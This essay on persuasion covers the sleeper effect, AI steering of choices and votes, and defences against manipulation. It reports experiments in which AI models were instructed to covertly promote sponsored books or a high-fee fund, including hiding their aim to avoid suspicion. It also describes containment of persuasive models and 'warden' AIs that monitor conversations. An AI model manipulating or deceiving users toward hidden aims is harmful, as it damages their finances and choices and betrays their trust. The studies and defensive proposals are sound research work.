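Someone may reject a message because she distrusts its source, then find it more persuasive weeks later because she remembers the message but not where it came from. Psychologists call this the *sleeper effect*. Hovland and colleagues coined the term after studying American soldiers in the Second World War, who seemed more influenced by an army film nine weeks after seeing it than after five days.

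The sleeper effect could let a persuader plant a claim that people dismiss at first and use later, but the evidence suggests this is harder than it sounds. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled 72 data sets in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004). Among people who had a reason to distrust the message, agreement rose by 0.08 standard deviations over time, but it rose just as much among people who had seen no message. The increase reached about 0.25 when people were motivated and able to think about the message and learned afterwards of a reason to distrust it.

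So the sleeper effect seems to need people who have thought about the arguments and found them convincing, and doesn't come from inattention. Suppose the nurse reads a detailed comparison of pensions and funds, is impressed, and then discovers that a fund company paid for it. She rejects its arguments, but a few weeks later she may remember them and forget who paid for the comparison, so waiting could help the persuader. The effect is small, though, and the studies typically had only about 27 people in the group that distrusted the message.

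### Small choices that add up

A persuader could also ignore important decisions and profit from many trivial ones. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4 percent chose one, compared with 61.2 percent when they talked to an AI instructed to promote those books.

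A warning and a "Sponsored" label lowered this only to 55.5 percent, a drop that could have been due to chance. When the researchers told the AI to hide its aim, the figure fell to 40.7 percent, but people also became worse at identifying the promoted books. An AI may therefore have to give up some influence to avoid suspicion, but it can still keep a lot.

People had little at stake, since only about a third kept their book when they could have a dollar instead. Losses on such choices can still add up. Suppose an assistant gets someone to overspend by £1 on each of 200 purchases a year. No single purchase justifies £3 worth of checking, but she loses £200 a year. If she suspected a pattern, it would be worth comparing the assistant's suggestions with a rival assistant's for a week.

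The experiment covered only one purchase, and people might notice the steering after a few dozen. It also isn't clear that the steering hurt them. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had encountered a persuasive AI.

### Elections

An election can matter a great deal to a country while giving each voter little reason to check what she hears. Suppose the wrong government would cost a voter £5,000, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Her expected loss from voting the wrong way is half a penny, so she has no financial reason to spend an evening checking a candidate's claims.

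Most people vote out of loyalty, principle or concern for others. AI seems to have more trouble changing settled political views, but voters with weaker views can decide a close election. If a persuader gets one voter in a hundred to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between the candidates changes by two percentage points.

Experiments show that AI can change political attitudes, but they don't show that it can swing an election. Participants agreed to talk to an AI and usually heard from only one side. In a real campaign, people can ignore the chatbot, opponents can use AI too, and much of the effect may fade before polling day. The danger is greatest if one side has far better access to voters, for instance because it controls an assistant many of them already use.

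### Defences that don't rely on people noticing

Some writers on AI safety want developers to let only a few designated employees talk to a newly trained and possibly very persuasive model. These employees would work in pairs, with limits on how often they exchange messages with the model, and would have no power to change the company's other systems. A weaker AI might also rephrase what the model writes. These precautions limit the damage a manipulated employee can do, even if nobody notices the manipulation. They are practical in a laboratory but not for a public product.

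For the public, one proposal is to have people's own AI systems read incoming messages first and explain their likely effect. Senders might also have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. The reasoning is that if an attacker's AI can predict that a message will lead someone into a mistake, an equally capable defender can predict it too. Like the strategy-stealing assumption, this depends on people having AI about as good as the attacker's.

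A critic of this proposal worries about conversations that look normal but lead someone step by step to a conclusion the attacker chose, perhaps about what is morally right. A screening AI might not be able to tell this from an honest change of mind. If it treated unexpected opinions as signs of manipulation, people might avoid expressing them, and the filters would shape what society could discuss. This problem seems serious for moral and political arguments, but less so for a false claim about a pension fund's fees.

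*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version. It asked 120 people to make four decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden aim, such as selling a fund with high fees. Some people also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could privately advise them. The manipulative AI achieved its aim 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one. In simulations where an AI took the human's place, even wardens much weaker than the manipulator helped.

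The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, lowering those assistants' success by 8.6 percentage points. If both kinds of error are equally costly, a warden does more good than harm when a fraction *f* of assistants are manipulative and

35*f* > 8.6(1 − *f*),

which is true when *f* is more than about 0.2. If giving in to manipulation costs ten times as much as a false alarm, *f* need only be about 0.024. That is more likely for a big decision, where a false alarm may cost a day's delay but bad advice could cost someone's savings. So it makes sense to rely on a warden mainly for important decisions, which means that someone has to recognise them.

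Institutions could do this for people. For example, a pension provider could make everyone who transfers a large sum wait a week and speak to an independent adviser. The nurse would then get the delay and the second opinion even if a chatbot had convinced her the transfer was routine. But a rule based on the size of a transfer wouldn't catch hundreds of £1 losses or influence on how she votes.

A short warning before every conversation would cover small matters as well as large ones. But Orchinik and Rand tested the effect on a single conversation, and people may stop reading a warning they see every day.

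Judging whether a claim is true on first encountering it is the best defence against repetition, but also the hardest to use. People would have to do this before they knew which claims would matter, and Ye and colleagues report that the protection seems to wear off after about two days.
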